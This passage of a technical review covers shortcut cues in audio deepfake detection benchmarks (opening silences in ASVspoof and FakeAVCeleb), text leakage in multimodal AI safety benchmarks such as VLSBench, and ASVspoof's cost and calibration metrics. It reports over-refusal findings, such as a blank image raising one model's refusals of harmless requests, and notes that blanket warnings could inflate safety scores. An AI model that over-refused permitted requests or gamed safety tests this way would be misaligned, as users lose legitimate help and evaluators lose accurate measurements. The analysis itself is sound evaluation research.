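The 2021 competition had the same problem because its logical access task reused the 2019 evaluation attacks. Müller's one-number network had EERs of 19.93% on that task and 17.42% on the deepfake task. AASIST's EER on logical access rose from 7.52% to 28.66% when Zhang and colleagues removed silence from the test audio, and retraining only lowered it to 27.66%. The organisers knew about the problem by then and included hidden subsets with the non-speech removed. Elabid and Arar report that the top systems did worse on these subsets, more so for text-to-speech than for voice conversion.

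### Fake videos that start with silence

*Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, showed the same fault in reverse in two of the most widely used audio-visual deepfake datasets. In these datasets, only the fake videos begin with a very brief silence, which was enough on its own to separate real from fake almost perfectly.

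*DeepFake Doctor* (2025) examines the opening silence in one of the datasets, FakeAVCeleb. The silence occurs in every type of manipulation that involves fake audio, and a single speech synthesiser produced all of that audio. A detector that learned from this dataset to treat opening silence as a sign of fake audio would be misled on ASVspoof 2019, where a long opening silence is a sign of real speech.

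Smeu and colleagues proposed training on real videos only, so that a detector can't learn the quirks of a particular set of fakes. Their detector, AVH-Align, looks for mismatches between sound and picture. This avoids the silence cue but doesn't guarantee that the detector will work on other datasets. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports an AUC of 28.5% for AVH-Align on a newer dataset whose fakes are better synchronised. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing gives 50%. AVH-Align therefore tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

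### What recent detectors respond to

Detectors built on large pre-trained speech models still respond to silence. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) studied three detectors that share a pre-trained model and have similar EERs on ASVspoof 5 (3.98% to 5.26%). They computed how much each moment of a recording contributed to the score, and three annotators labelled the most influential moments in 100 recordings. A version of AASIST responded mostly to silence and background sound, CA-MHFA to individual speech sounds, and SLS to word endings and the overall spectrum. A natural breath was one of the few things that often moved all three detectors towards "bona fide".

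Staněk and colleagues then tested this by replacing each detector's internal representation of non-speech moments almost entirely with the average for bona fide silence. At the original threshold, the share of spoofs that AASIST accepted rose from 4.06% to 99.99%. SLS's share rose to 47.01%, and CA-MHFA's hardly changed.

But AASIST's EER only rose to 5.08%. Its scores for both classes had moved towards bona fide, but bona fide files still mostly scored higher than spoofed ones. So AASIST can do almost as well without the original silence, provided someone resets the threshold. A tester who looked only at EER would have missed the effect almost completely. The 99.99% does not estimate what a real attacker would achieve, since the change was made to the detector's internal representation and not to a recording.

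*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) also analyses a detector on ASVspoof 5, one speech sound at a time, and finds especially strong effects for several vowels, for fricatives such as "s", and for silence. Neither study shows whether the silences in ASVspoof 5 are a shortcut or genuine evidence of spoofing. Testing a network that receives only the duration of the silences would be an easy first step towards finding out.

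### Checks for a new benchmark

The easiest check is the single-feature baseline. Before releasing a dataset, organisers can train a trivial classifier on each property that shouldn't help, such as file length, loudness or opening silence. If one of these classifiers does much better than chance, they can repair the data or at least publish the result next to the real detectors' scores. For a test that pairs pictures with text, the equivalent is to withhold the picture, and models can pass some multimodal safety tests without it. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) builds this check into the detector by adding a component that responds only to the pattern of silences, next to others that look for real artefacts. On the 2019 data, this component supplied very strong evidence against attack A10, where the others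 were weak, so the detector's success there may depend on the silences rather than on real artefacts.

Baselines reveal only the cues that somebody thought to test. Listening to the files, as Chettri and colleagues did, can reveal others, and altering the cues in the recordings then shows which ones matter to a given detector. Testers should try both adding and removing each cue, and they should count decisions at a fixed threshold as well as report the EER.

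Prevention requires putting both classes through the same processing. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, showed how much damage a mismatch can do by planting one in the 2019 data. They altered only the bona fide files in training, and then altered either the bona fide or the spoofed files in the test. A classical statistical detector, whose EER on the unaltered data was 7.92%, gave these results:

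| Alteration | EER, bona fide test files altered | EER, spoofed test files altered |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 99.99% |
| Added white noise | 0.00% | 99.98% |
| Non-speech set to zero | 2.40% | 81.67% |
| Changed loudness | 7.61% | 8.44% |

If an organiser had accidentally compressed only one class, the competition would have published the results in the first column, and the detector would have looked perfect. Loudness made little difference to this detector, so not every mismatch is dangerous, but it is hard to predict which ones are.

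Matching the classes after a dataset is built is less reliable than matching them from the start. Version 2.0 of the 2017 data still had its clicks, and Elabid and Arar found that their standard trimming left part of the silence cue. Organisers need to rerun the single-feature baseline after each repair.

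## VLSBench: safety tests that can be passed without the image

A typical safety test for a vision-language model pairs a picture with a written request and records whether the model refuses. In most tests available in 2024, the request described the danger shown in the picture, so a model could pass by reacting to the words alone. Similarly, a detector could do well on ASVspoof 2019 by measuring the silence before the first word.

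Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found this while trying to explain a strange result. Another group had reported that safety training on text alone worked better than training on pictures and text together, even for models that accept pictures. When Hu and colleagues looked at the benchmarks, they found pairs such as a picture of gambling with a request that mentioned an "online gambling site". They named the problem visual safety information leakage. For a judge J, a text T and an image I, a harmful pair leaks when

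J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe.

The judge can classify the pair as unsafe from the text alone. VLSBench estimates how common this is by running a safety classifier over four benchmarks, with and without the images. In VLSafe, the classifier marked 91.35% of the pairs as unsafe with the images and 91.08% without them. The difference was under one percentage point in all four benchmarks. With GPT-4o as the judge, the difference reached 4.95 points in one benchmark, so the classifier may have made too little use of the images. Even then, the great majority of harmful pairs could be identified from the text alone.

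### Removing the leak

VLSBench has 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself. In one of them, the text asks about "fast results with this equipment" and the picture shows drugs and syringes. With a picture of a rowing machine, the same text would be an ordinary question about exercise.

Hu and colleagues built the set by having language models write harmful requests, some from a list of dangerous objects and scenes and others from existing photographs. GPT-4o rewrote each request to remove the words that revealed the harm, then discarded any that were still harmful or had lost their original meaning. For requests without a photograph, an image generator made pictures from a description until a checking model found the dangerous content in one. GPT-4o then removed pairs that were mismatched or harmless, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

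The table shows safety rates, in percent, for one small open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, after different kinds of safety training. On VLSBench, the safety rate is the share of responses that refuse or warn about the danger. The first three columns show results on older benchmarks with leakage.

| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.07 | 50.61 | 25.32 | 6.60 |
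| Example answers, text only | 95.75 | 96.40 | 99.64 | 13.99 |
| Example answers, images and text | 81.93 | 99.20 | 95.95 | 21.26 |
| Preferences, text only | 90.07 | 90.60 | 98.02 | 13.99 |
| Preferences, images and text | 97.14 | 96.60 | 99.91 | 27.01 |

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the text-only version used the same data without the images, whereas the two sets of example answers came from different collections. On the old benchmarks, text-only preference training came within 2 to 7 points of the version with images. On VLSBench, its safety rate was about half that of the version with images.

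The advantage of training with images was much smaller for a stronger model. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on VLSBench rose from 13.77% to 67.42% after training on text-only examples and to 78.39% after training on images and text, so text alone produced 83% of the improvement. Some of that improvement may be general caution, because every pair in VLSBench is dangerous and a model that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%.

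*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SaLAD, a benchmark of dangerous and safe items. In one dangerous item, a cyclist asks for advice on a 60-kilometre ride and shares a photograph of their gear, which doesn't include a helmet. The model passes only if it names the hazard, so a refusal alone counts as a failure. The best of 18 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 57.20% of the dangerous items and 99.58% of the safe ones, so its problem was missing hazards rather than being overcautious. The wording may still reveal which items are dangerous, since Lou and colleagues made the safe items by rewriting some of the dangerous questions. Running the models on the text alone would test this.

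### What triggers a refusal

Lou and colleagues also applied the VLSBench criteria to 11 earlier benchmarks and classed seven as leaking. Researchers don't always agree on which benchmarks leak. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses both VLSBench and FigStep to test harmless text with a dangerous image, although FigStep is one of the seven. FigStep turns harmful requests into pictures of text, so whether it leaks probably depends on whether the tester repeats the request in the accompanying message.

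Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support for the VLSBench finding in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They combined 472 harmful topics with three types of request and eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph and a harmful picture. When the request was openly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time regardless of the image. They also found an average of 88 neurons per model that contribute to refusing harmful text, but no comparable group for images. They conclude that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image".

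Their own results show some exceptions. Given a fixed, neutral request for the steps of the activity in the picture, four of the models refused about 89% to 93% of harmful pictures, while the other six refused between 10% and 62%. The four do seem to react to a picture when the meaning of the request depends on it, although we would need their refusal rates for the same request with harmless pictures to be sure. When the picture contained the harmful request as written words, refusals rose to between 62% and 100% across the ten models, as we would expect if safety training on text carries over to any text the model can read.

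Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call Li's conclusion incorrect in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests, none of which mentions an image. Refusal rates changed clearly in 17 of 22 model settings, rising in ten and falling in seven. With the picture, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests, up from 40.0%, and one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of the harmful requests, down from 61.8%.

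The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the white rectangle, so the effect came from the presence of an image, not its content. Li's claim is too broad as worded. The blank-image results show that removing an image and replacing it with a blank one are different controls, but they don't show that models recognise danger in pictures. In Li's data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 76.9% of openly harmful requests when they came with a harmful picture. That is 13.8 points lower than with no image, 8.3 points lower than with a blank one and 14.0 points lower than with a harmless photograph. The harmless photograph is the best comparison for isolating the effect of the harmful content.

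### Removing the image, the question or both

Benchmarks that test knowledge instead of safety have the same problem, but their controls are more developed. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, run each multiple-choice item in four conditions: complete, without the image, without the question, and with only the answer options. One item asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted. A model can answer from the question alone, or from the map and the options, so the item is redundant. Other items need only the image, only the text, or both.

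To check such diagnoses, the researchers had people answer 3,000 items from three well-known benchmarks with either the image or the question hidden. Comparing only the models' correct answers across the four conditions matched the human labels on 41.5% of items, where guessing would match 25%. A statistical method that also analyses each item's content raised the agreement to 61.3%. The human labels are uncertain too, because an image or question counted as sufficient if at least three of five people answered correctly with it. On a question with two options, five people guessing would reach that threshold half the time. The controls are therefore safer for judging a whole benchmark than for discarding individual questions.

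Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, ran these controls on a new set of questions about Polish culture and language. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Model and question type | Complete | Image removed | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, multiple choice | 62.52 | 23.95 | 47.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, multiple choice | 61.28 | 4.35 | 53.03 |
| GPT-5.4, open-ended | 56.55 | 7.63 | 0.00 |
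| Claude Sonnet 5, open-ended | 54.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both models clearly needed the image, but on multiple choice Claude Sonnet 5 kept 87% of its accuracy without the question, because the image and options were usually enough to identify one answer. Chance can't explain this, since the testers rotated the options and required the right choice in every order, which reduces the success rate of random guessing to 0.38%. The open-ended questions don't have this weakness.

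The effect of removing the image is harder to interpret in a safety test, where the outcome is a refusal. When Hu and colleagues removed the images from 200 VLSBench pairs, InternVL2.5-8B's safety rate fell from 17.0% to 12.5%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, and its outright refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%. Harmless text is unlikely to seem more dangerous without a picture, so the model may have declined because a request about "this equipment" makes little sense on its own. A judge has to record such answers separately from refusals on safety grounds.

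Swapping an input can reveal more than removing it. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify the sound in short videos. When they replaced the soundtrack with silence, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still answered 59.2% correctly, because the picture can suggest the sound, as when a church bell is visible. When they put a different sound over the same pictures, its accuracy fell to almost zero because it was still answering from the picture.

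Some newer benchmarks screen for shortcuts during construction. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) has the model that generates the items revise any that can be solved from one input, and also checks for questions that reveal the content of the other inputs. This should reduce leakage, but the screening depends on a model's judgement, so the finished set still needs the controls.

### When the text points the wrong way

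A benchmark designer might try to stop models from relying on text alone by choosing items whose words are misleading. For *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 video clips, many of them sarcastic, in which the words suggest one feeling and the speaker's face or voice conveys the opposite. In another 280 clips, the words give the right answer and an expression or gesture is misleading. For each clip, the model only has to decide whether the speaker's sentiment is positive or negative.

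No general-purpose multimodal model the researchers tested got more than 32.7% of the first group right. A text-only model got 5.5%, but reversing all of its answers gave 94.4%, still with no sound or picture. The text contained almost everything needed to answer, but the model usually chose the opposite of the correct answer, as in the experiment by Shim and colleagues where a planted cue produced an equal error rate near 100%. This happened because the researchers kept a clip for this group only if most of a panel of text-only models misread it.

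The same reversal solved only 0.7% of the 280 other clips. A model that always reverses the answer the words suggest will therefore fail on almost all of them, so a tester has to report results for both groups. Testers can also compare one model's scores on different inputs. Adding a transcript to the muted video lowered three vision-language models' scores on the misleading clips by 46.1 to 53.1 points, so the models could use the visual evidence but followed the words when they were available.

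A similar trick would work on VLSBench. Its texts are harmless but every pairing of text and image is dangerous, so a model could get a perfect score by treating harmless wording as a sign of danger. A stricter test would show each text twice, once with a dangerous image and once with a safe one. A model that relied only on the text would give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

### Spoken requests and their transcripts

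A model that complies with a harmful request read aloud may also comply with the same words when typed, so its compliance alone doesn't show that its safety training fails to extend to speech. Suppose a model complies with 12 of 100 harmful spoken requests, and with 9 of those 12 when they are typed. Speech can then account for at most three of the failures, and even those may be ordinary variation between runs. Testers have to compare the results request by request, because a model can fail on equal numbers of spoken and typed requests without failing on the same ones.

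Published comparisons do not show that speech is generally less safe than text. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that refusal of harmful requests carries over from text to speech "with little loss", but that models reveal far more private information in its harder audio privacy tests than in the text versions. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 tended to give more toxic responses to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to written ones. That evaluation also accounts for whether the model understood the prompt. This matters because a model that mishears a harmful request may answer a harmless one instead, or refuse because it cannot make out the request.

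Good results need the same comparison. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses 588 harmful requests read word for word by a synthetic voice, and acknowledges that the models may be transferring what they learned from text. One model in the study, DeSTA2.5, receives a transcript along with the audio, so it could refuse every request from the transcript alone. A test of hearing itself has to keep the words fixed and change something a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker or the tone of voice. It would also be sensible to test the typed request with a silent clip attached, since a blank picture can change refusal rates. These comparisons also matter for the audio attack benchmarks discussed later.

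### Redundant text in ordinary use

People often describe what they photograph, and many videos come with captions, so a benchmark with leakage may be closer to real use than one without it. VLSBench pairs many generated images with questions that GPT-4o rewrote to sound innocent, and Lou and colleagues criticise other benchmarks of implicit danger for questions that nobody would really ask. A test meant to estimate how often a product will fail should include items whose text gives away the image in the same proportion as they occur in real use.

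Suppose a model fails on 2% of dangerous requests where the text reveals the danger and on 60% where only the picture does. If the second kind makes up 5% of dangerous requests, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. That could be an accurate forecast for ordinary users, but it is a poor measure of the model's visual safety. Like the averages in ASVspoof 2015, it doesn't account for an attacker, who would choose the second kind, where the failure rate is 60%.

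## From equal error rate to decision cost: how ASVspoof changed its metrics

The equal error rate (EER) ignores how often an attack occurs and how much damage it does, both of which determine how much a failure matters. ASVspoof ranked detectors by EER in 2015 and 2017. *t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that testing countermeasures by themselves with a standard metric let researchers take part without any experience of speaker verification. It also proposes a replacement metric, which the organisers adopted in 2019. They changed the metrics again for ASVspoof 5.

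### Why the organisers gave up the EER

A bank has to fix its threshold in advance, whereas the evaluator uses the labels to find the EER's threshold afterwards. The bank also has no reason to want the two error rates to be equal. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects 99% of access requests to come from the account holders. One fraud may cost this bank far more than one annoyed customer, but frauds are so rare that turning away customers could still cost more in total.

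Researchers in speaker verification had already faced this problem. Since 1996, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run its speaker recognition tests with a detection cost function, or DCF. For each type of error, the evaluator multiplies three numbers: how common the situation is in which the error can occur, how much the error costs, and how often the system makes it in that situation. The sum of these products is the average cost of a decision. The evaluator chooses the first two numbers before the test, and the test measures the third.

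### The tandem cost of 2019

A countermeasure in a bank works together with a verifier, and a caller gets in only if both accept. The tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, measures the cost of the pair. It counts four ways of going wrong:

| Caller | Error | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Countermeasure rejects | Countermeasure's miss rate |
| Customer | Countermeasure accepts, verifier rejects | (1 − countermeasure's miss rate) × verifier's miss rate |
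| Impostor using their own voice | Both accept | (1 − countermeasure's miss rate) × verifier's false alarm rate |
| Spoof | Both accept | Countermeasure's false alarm rate × share of spoofs the verifier accepts |

In 2019 the organisers supplied the verifier and fixed its threshold, and the teams submitted only countermeasure scores. The verifier's error rates then become constants, and the formula shortens to

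t-DCF = C₀ + C₁ · P_miss + C₂ · P_fa,

where P_miss and P_fa are the countermeasure's error rates. C₀ is the cost of the verifier's own mistakes, which remains even if the countermeasure is perfect. C₁ is the weight on misses. C₂ is the product of how common spoofs are, what a successful one costs, and the share of spoofs that the verifier accepts.

Suppose spoofs make up 5% of calls and each successful one costs ten times as much as turning away a customer. For an attack that fools the verifier 90% of the time, C₂ is 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45. For one that fools it 10% of the time, C₂ is 0.05, so letting it through costs a ninth as much. The published figure is the total cost divided by the cost of accepting everything or rejecting everything, whichever is lower.

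The new metric changed the order of some systems. Among the single-model logical access entries from 2019, Nautsch and colleagues report one with an EER of 4.04% and a t-DCF of 0.1655, and another with an EER of 5.06% and a t-DCF of 0.1562. The second was worse at the threshold where its two error rates were equal, but better at the threshold that minimised the cost. Both were scored with the same verifier and the same three constants, so the reversal comes entirely from the weights and the choice of threshold.

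Kinnunen and colleagues found a similar reversal when they rescored the leading 2015 entries in 2018. System A had the lowest EER, 1.57% against 2.55% for system B. But if spoofs made up 5% of attempts, B had the lower cost, 0.1684 against 0.1735. The difference is small. The cost would have been 0.1601 with a perfect countermeasure and 0.4061 with none, so A removed about 95% of the avoidable cost and B about 97%.

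The t-DCF multiplies the error rates of the countermeasure and the verifier, treating their errors as independent. Kinnunen and colleagues defend this in the 2020 paper because it lets different parties test the two components separately. But the independence assumption can mislead when the evaluator pools several attacks, as the 2019 ranking did. Suppose two attacks are equally common, and the verifier accepts 90% of the first and 10% of the second. One countermeasure lets through 20% of the first attack and none of the second, while another lets through none of the first and 20% of the second. Both have a pooled false alarm rate of 10%, and the verifier accepts 50% of spoofs on average, so the formula gives a spoof success rate of 5% for both. The true rates are 9% with the first countermeasure and 1% with the second. Calculating a separate cost for each attack avoids this error, which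 is another reason to publish results attack by attack.

### A cost for systems with a single score

The t-DCF needs two scores for every recording. Some newer systems have only one, because a single model judges both whether the voice matches and whether it is genuine. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed an "architecture-agnostic" cost that works for any system with a single score:

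a-DCF = C_miss · π_tar · P_miss + C_fa,non · π_non · P_fa,non + C_fa,spf · π_spf · P_fa,spf.

The three terms cover rejecting the right person, accepting an impostor who speaks in their own voice, and accepting a spoof. In each term, C is the cost of the error and π is the assumed share of callers of that kind. All three error rates depend on the same threshold.

An earlier competition for such systems, in 2022, used three EERs, one of which pooled ordinary impostors and spoofs into a single class. Shim and colleagues strongly discourage this pooled EER because it depends on the ratio of impostors to spoofs in the test set. If a system accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 20% of spoofs at a given threshold, its pooled false alarm rate is 10.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 2.9% on a test with nine ordinary impostors for every spoof. The a-DCF also depends on these proportions,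 but the evaluator has to set them explicitly.

Shim and colleagues compared eight systems, only one of which produced the two scores that a t-DCF needs. Two of the single-model systems show why the assumed proportions matter:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| EER against spoofs | 0.58% | 1.23% |
| EER against ordinary impostors | 1.82% | 1.27% |
| Pooled EER | 1.19% | 1.25% |
| a-DCF if 5% of callers are spoofs | 0.0222 | 0.0268 |
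| a-DCF if 1% of callers are spoofs | 0.0578 | 0.0417 |

The first system stops more spoofs, so it is the better choice when they are common. When spoofs are rare, the second system's advantage against ordinary impostors matters more. A buyer who looked only at the pooled EER would choose the first system in both cases.

ASVspoof 5 ranked complete verification systems by a rescaled a-DCF, 1.58 · P_miss + 0.16 · P_fa,non + 0.84 · P_fa,spf. A system that rejects 4% of customers and accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and 10% of spoofs would have an a-DCF of 0.063 + 0.003 + 0.084 = 0.150. Accepting ordinary impostors gets little weight because the organisers assumed that they make up less than 1% of callers.

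Under the closed rules, Wang and colleagues report an a-DCF of 0.2954 for team T24 and 0.3173 for T47. The order reversed under the t-DCF, which pairs each team's countermeasure with the organisers' verifier, with T24 at 0.6175 and T47 at 0.5261. This suggests that T47 had the better countermeasure even though T24's complete system was better.

The metric can also influence how engineers build systems. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) describes a verifier trained directly on a differentiable version of the a-DCF. Such a system is optimized for the evaluator's assumptions about error costs and attack frequency, which may not match those of the bank that buys it.

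### The ASVspoof 5 formula for detectors

For detectors tested without a verifier, ASVspoof 5 used a simpler cost:

DCF = β · P_miss + P_fa, where β = (C_miss / C_fa) × (1 − π_spf) / π_spf.

Wang and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 1, the cost of a false alarm at 10 and the share of spoofs at 5%. This gives β = 0.1 × 19 = 1.90, so a percentage point in the miss rate adds nearly twice as much to the decision cost as a point in the false alarm rate.

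An extra percentage point on the miss rate adds more to the total cost than an extra point on the false alarm rate, even though accepting a spoof costs 10 and rejecting a real person costs 1. This is because 950 of every 1,000 recordings are bona fide and only 50 are spoofed. One point therefore means 9.5 more real people rejected, at a total cost of 9.5, compared with half a spoof more accepted, at a cost of 5.

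The ten recordings used earlier to explain the EER give these costs:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0% | 40% | 1.90 × 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 |
| 0.0 | 20% | 20% | 1.90 × 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.58 |
| 1.2 | 40% | 0% | 1.90 × 0.40 + 0 = 0.76 |

The cost at the equal-error threshold, zero, is 45% higher than at a threshold of −1.0, and no other threshold brings the cost below 0.40. Accepting every recording, which is the same as using no detector, gives no misses and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its cost is 1. A detector with a cost of 1 or more is therefore no better than none.

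### Minimum cost and actual cost

The minimum cost, or minDCF, is the cost at the best threshold in hindsight. Unlike the EER, it can give the two error rates different weights, but the evaluator still needs the labels to find the threshold. The actual cost, or actDCF, uses a threshold that the organisers set before seeing the data. In ASVspoof 5, that threshold was −log β, or about −0.64.

The threshold comes from treating each score as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the recording's probability if it is bona fide divided by its probability if it is spoofed. At a score of −0.64, the recording is 1.9 times as probable if it is spoofed. This cancels the factor of 1.9 by which costs and frequencies favour acceptance, so accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost. At any higher score, accepting has the lower expected cost. For the ten example recordings, a threshold of −0.64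 happens to give the same decisions as −1.0, so the actual cost equals the minimum, 0.40.

Calibration is how well scores support decisions at a threshold set in advance. A detector can rank recordings very well and still be badly calibrated if its scores are on the wrong scale or shift when conditions change. The AASIST detector that accepted 99.99% of spoofs after Staněk and colleagues altered its representation of silence is an example, because its EER hardly changed.

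Cllr, the cost of the log-likelihood ratio, evaluates a detector's scores without a decision threshold. Each recording gets a penalty that grows as its score more strongly favours the wrong class. A score of 0 favours neither class and gets a penalty of 1 bit. For a bona fide recording, the penalty is 0.07 bits if the score is 3 and 4.4 bits if it is −3. Cllr is the average penalty, with both classes counting equally. Lower values are better, and a detector with a Cllr of 1 or more is no more useful than a coin toss.

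Kinnunen and colleagues had already measured in 2020 how much a preset threshold can cost. They took the two best entries from each part of the 2019 competition and set the countermeasure threshold first on the evaluation data, in hindsight, and then on the development data, as a real user would have to. (They also adjusted the verifier's threshold, which is why the hindsight values are lower than the official results.)

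| Entry | Threshold set in hindsight | Threshold set on development data |
|---|---|---|
| Logical access, first place (T05) | 0.0367 | 0.3260 |
| Logical access, second place (T45) | 0.0785 | 0.4989 |
| Physical access, first place (T28) | 0.0715 | 0.0718 |
| Physical access, second place (T45) | 0.0740 | 0.0769 |

The cost rose almost ninefold for the logical access winner. Kinnunen and colleagues suggest that the logical access attacks were more varied, whereas one simulation procedure had generated all the replay attacks for physical access. A threshold chosen on familiar attacks seems to work only if new attacks get similar scores.

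### T45 and T27

In ASVspoof 5, T45 had the lowest minimum cost of the 34 detectors entered under the open rules. (It is not the 2019 entry of the same name.) Wang and colleagues give these results for the top three:

| Entry | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Cllr | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 0.0750 | 1.0000 | 0.7923 | 2.59% |
| T36 | 0.0936 | 1.0000 | 0.8874 | 3.41% |
| T27 | 0.0937 | 0.1375 | 0.1927 | 3.42% |

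T45 was the best detector in its track, but its scores all lay between 0 and 1, probably because they were probabilities. The preset threshold of −0.64 was below all of them, so the system accepted every recording, as if there were no detector. Its miss rate was 0, its false alarm rate was 1, and its actual cost was 1.90 × 0 + 1 = 1.0.

The same thing happens if we convert the ten example scores to probabilities. The lowest, −2.5, becomes 0.08 and the highest, 2.9, becomes 0.95. The scores stay in the same order, so the EER is still 20% and the minimum cost is still 0.40. But all ten are now above the −0.64 threshold, so the actual cost rises from 0.40 to 1.0.

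T45's Cllr looks poor for the same reason. In Cllr, a score of 0 means that the evidence favors neither class, so even a perfect detector that gave every bona fide recording a 1 and every spoof a 0 would have a Cllr of 0.73. T45's 0.79 is close to the best that scores in this range can achieve.

Wang and colleagues also calculated T45's decision cost at different thresholds by varying the assumed share of spoofs from 0.1% to 99.9%. Over most of that range, its decision cost equalled that of accepting or rejecting every recording. With the competition's error costs, the threshold falls between 0 and 1 only if spoofs make up between about 9% and 21% of recordings, so T45's raw scores could be useful only in that range.

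The repair is one line of code that applies the logit function, log(y / (1 − y)), which turns a probability y into a score that can be any real number. A probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.1 becomes −2.2. The threshold of −0.64 then corresponds to a probability of 0.345. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit to T45's scores, its costs fell sharply and came closer to those of an ideally calibrated version. The function has no settings to tune, so the improvement did not come from using the evaluation labels.

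The logit of a network's output probability recovers the log-likelihood ratio only if the network learned from balanced classes. ASVspoof 5's training set has about 8.7 spoofed recordings for every bona fide one, so a network trained on it without correction could produce scores that are too low by log 8.7, or about 2.2, even after the logit.

T27 avoided this problem by using logistic regression, a standard method that learns from labelled examples how to turn raw scores into log-likelihood ratios. Its minimum cost and EER were almost identical to T36's, but its actual cost was 0.1375, the lowest in the track, compared with 1.0 for T36. T27's calibration still wasn't perfect, since its actual cost was 47% above its minimum. An unnamed entry in twelfth place had an actual cost much closer to its minimum (0.1669 against 0.1665), but it was worse at telling the classes apart, so its actual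 cost was higher than T27's.

Fourteen of the 34 entries had an actual cost of exactly 1.0000. In the closed condition, the winner, T32, had a minimum cost of 0.2436 but an actual cost of 0.9956, while T24, which placed third, had a minimum cost of 0.2975 and an actual cost of 0.2976. Ranking by actual cost would have changed the winner in both conditions.

The organisers had reasons not to rank teams by actual cost. The rules encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require it, so T45 broke no rules. Wang and colleagues also argue that separating the classes is harder than rescaling the scores, and that a ranking by actual cost alone could place a promising detector low because of a trivial fault. This argument is convincing for T45, whose cost with ideal calibration would be 0.075, little more than half of T27's actual cost.

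Rescaling the scores is a less convincing fix for the 2019 winner. Kinnunen and colleagues had already chosen its threshold to suit the development data, and a rescaling learned from the same data would have faced the same new attacks. The minimum cost does not distinguish a detector whose scores are on the wrong scale from one whose scores shift under new attacks, but only the first is easy to fix. Wang and colleagues say that future editions may adopt calibration-sensitive metrics as the primary ones.

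### The case for simpler metrics

Not every competition has followed ASVspoof. RADAR 2026, a later competition in detecting fake audio, kept the EER because it is simple and makes results easy to compare. The EER has no weights to dispute, and a decade of papers report it. ASVspoof 5 still published EERs for continuity.

The results from ASVspoof 5 give this position some support. Ranking by minimum cost instead of EER left the top three unchanged under both the open and closed rules, and moved the next few entries by only a place or two. Large differences appeared only with the actual cost. If an organiser doesn't intend to test thresholds, replacing the EER with a minimum cost may change little.

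AT-ADD 2026, another audio competition, instead had teams submit decisions, which it scored by Macro-F1. This makes choosing the threshold part of the task, and a team with T45's scores would have to notice the problem before submitting. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. To calculate F1 for a class, double the number of recordings correctly assigned to it, then divide by the sum of that doubled count and the number of errors involving the class.

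Macro-F1 also weights errors implicitly, and the weights depend on the proportion of spoofed recordings in the test. Suppose a detector gets 20% of each class wrong. On a test with 100 bona fide and 100 spoofed recordings, its Macro-F1 is 0.80. With 900 spoofed recordings and the same error rates, the F1 for the bona fide class drops to 0.44, because the detector accepts 180 spoofed recordings and only 80 bona fide ones, and the Macro-F1 falls to 0.66.

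The weights in a cost function are at least visible, but that doesn't make them right. When Kinnunen and colleagues rescored the ten leading entries from 2017, two of them swapped places depending on how common they assumed spoofs to be:

| 2017 entry | EER | Place by cost if 1% of attempts are spoofs | Place by cost if 5% are spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S02 | 12.41% | Ninth | Second |
| S06 | 17.96% | Second | Ninth |

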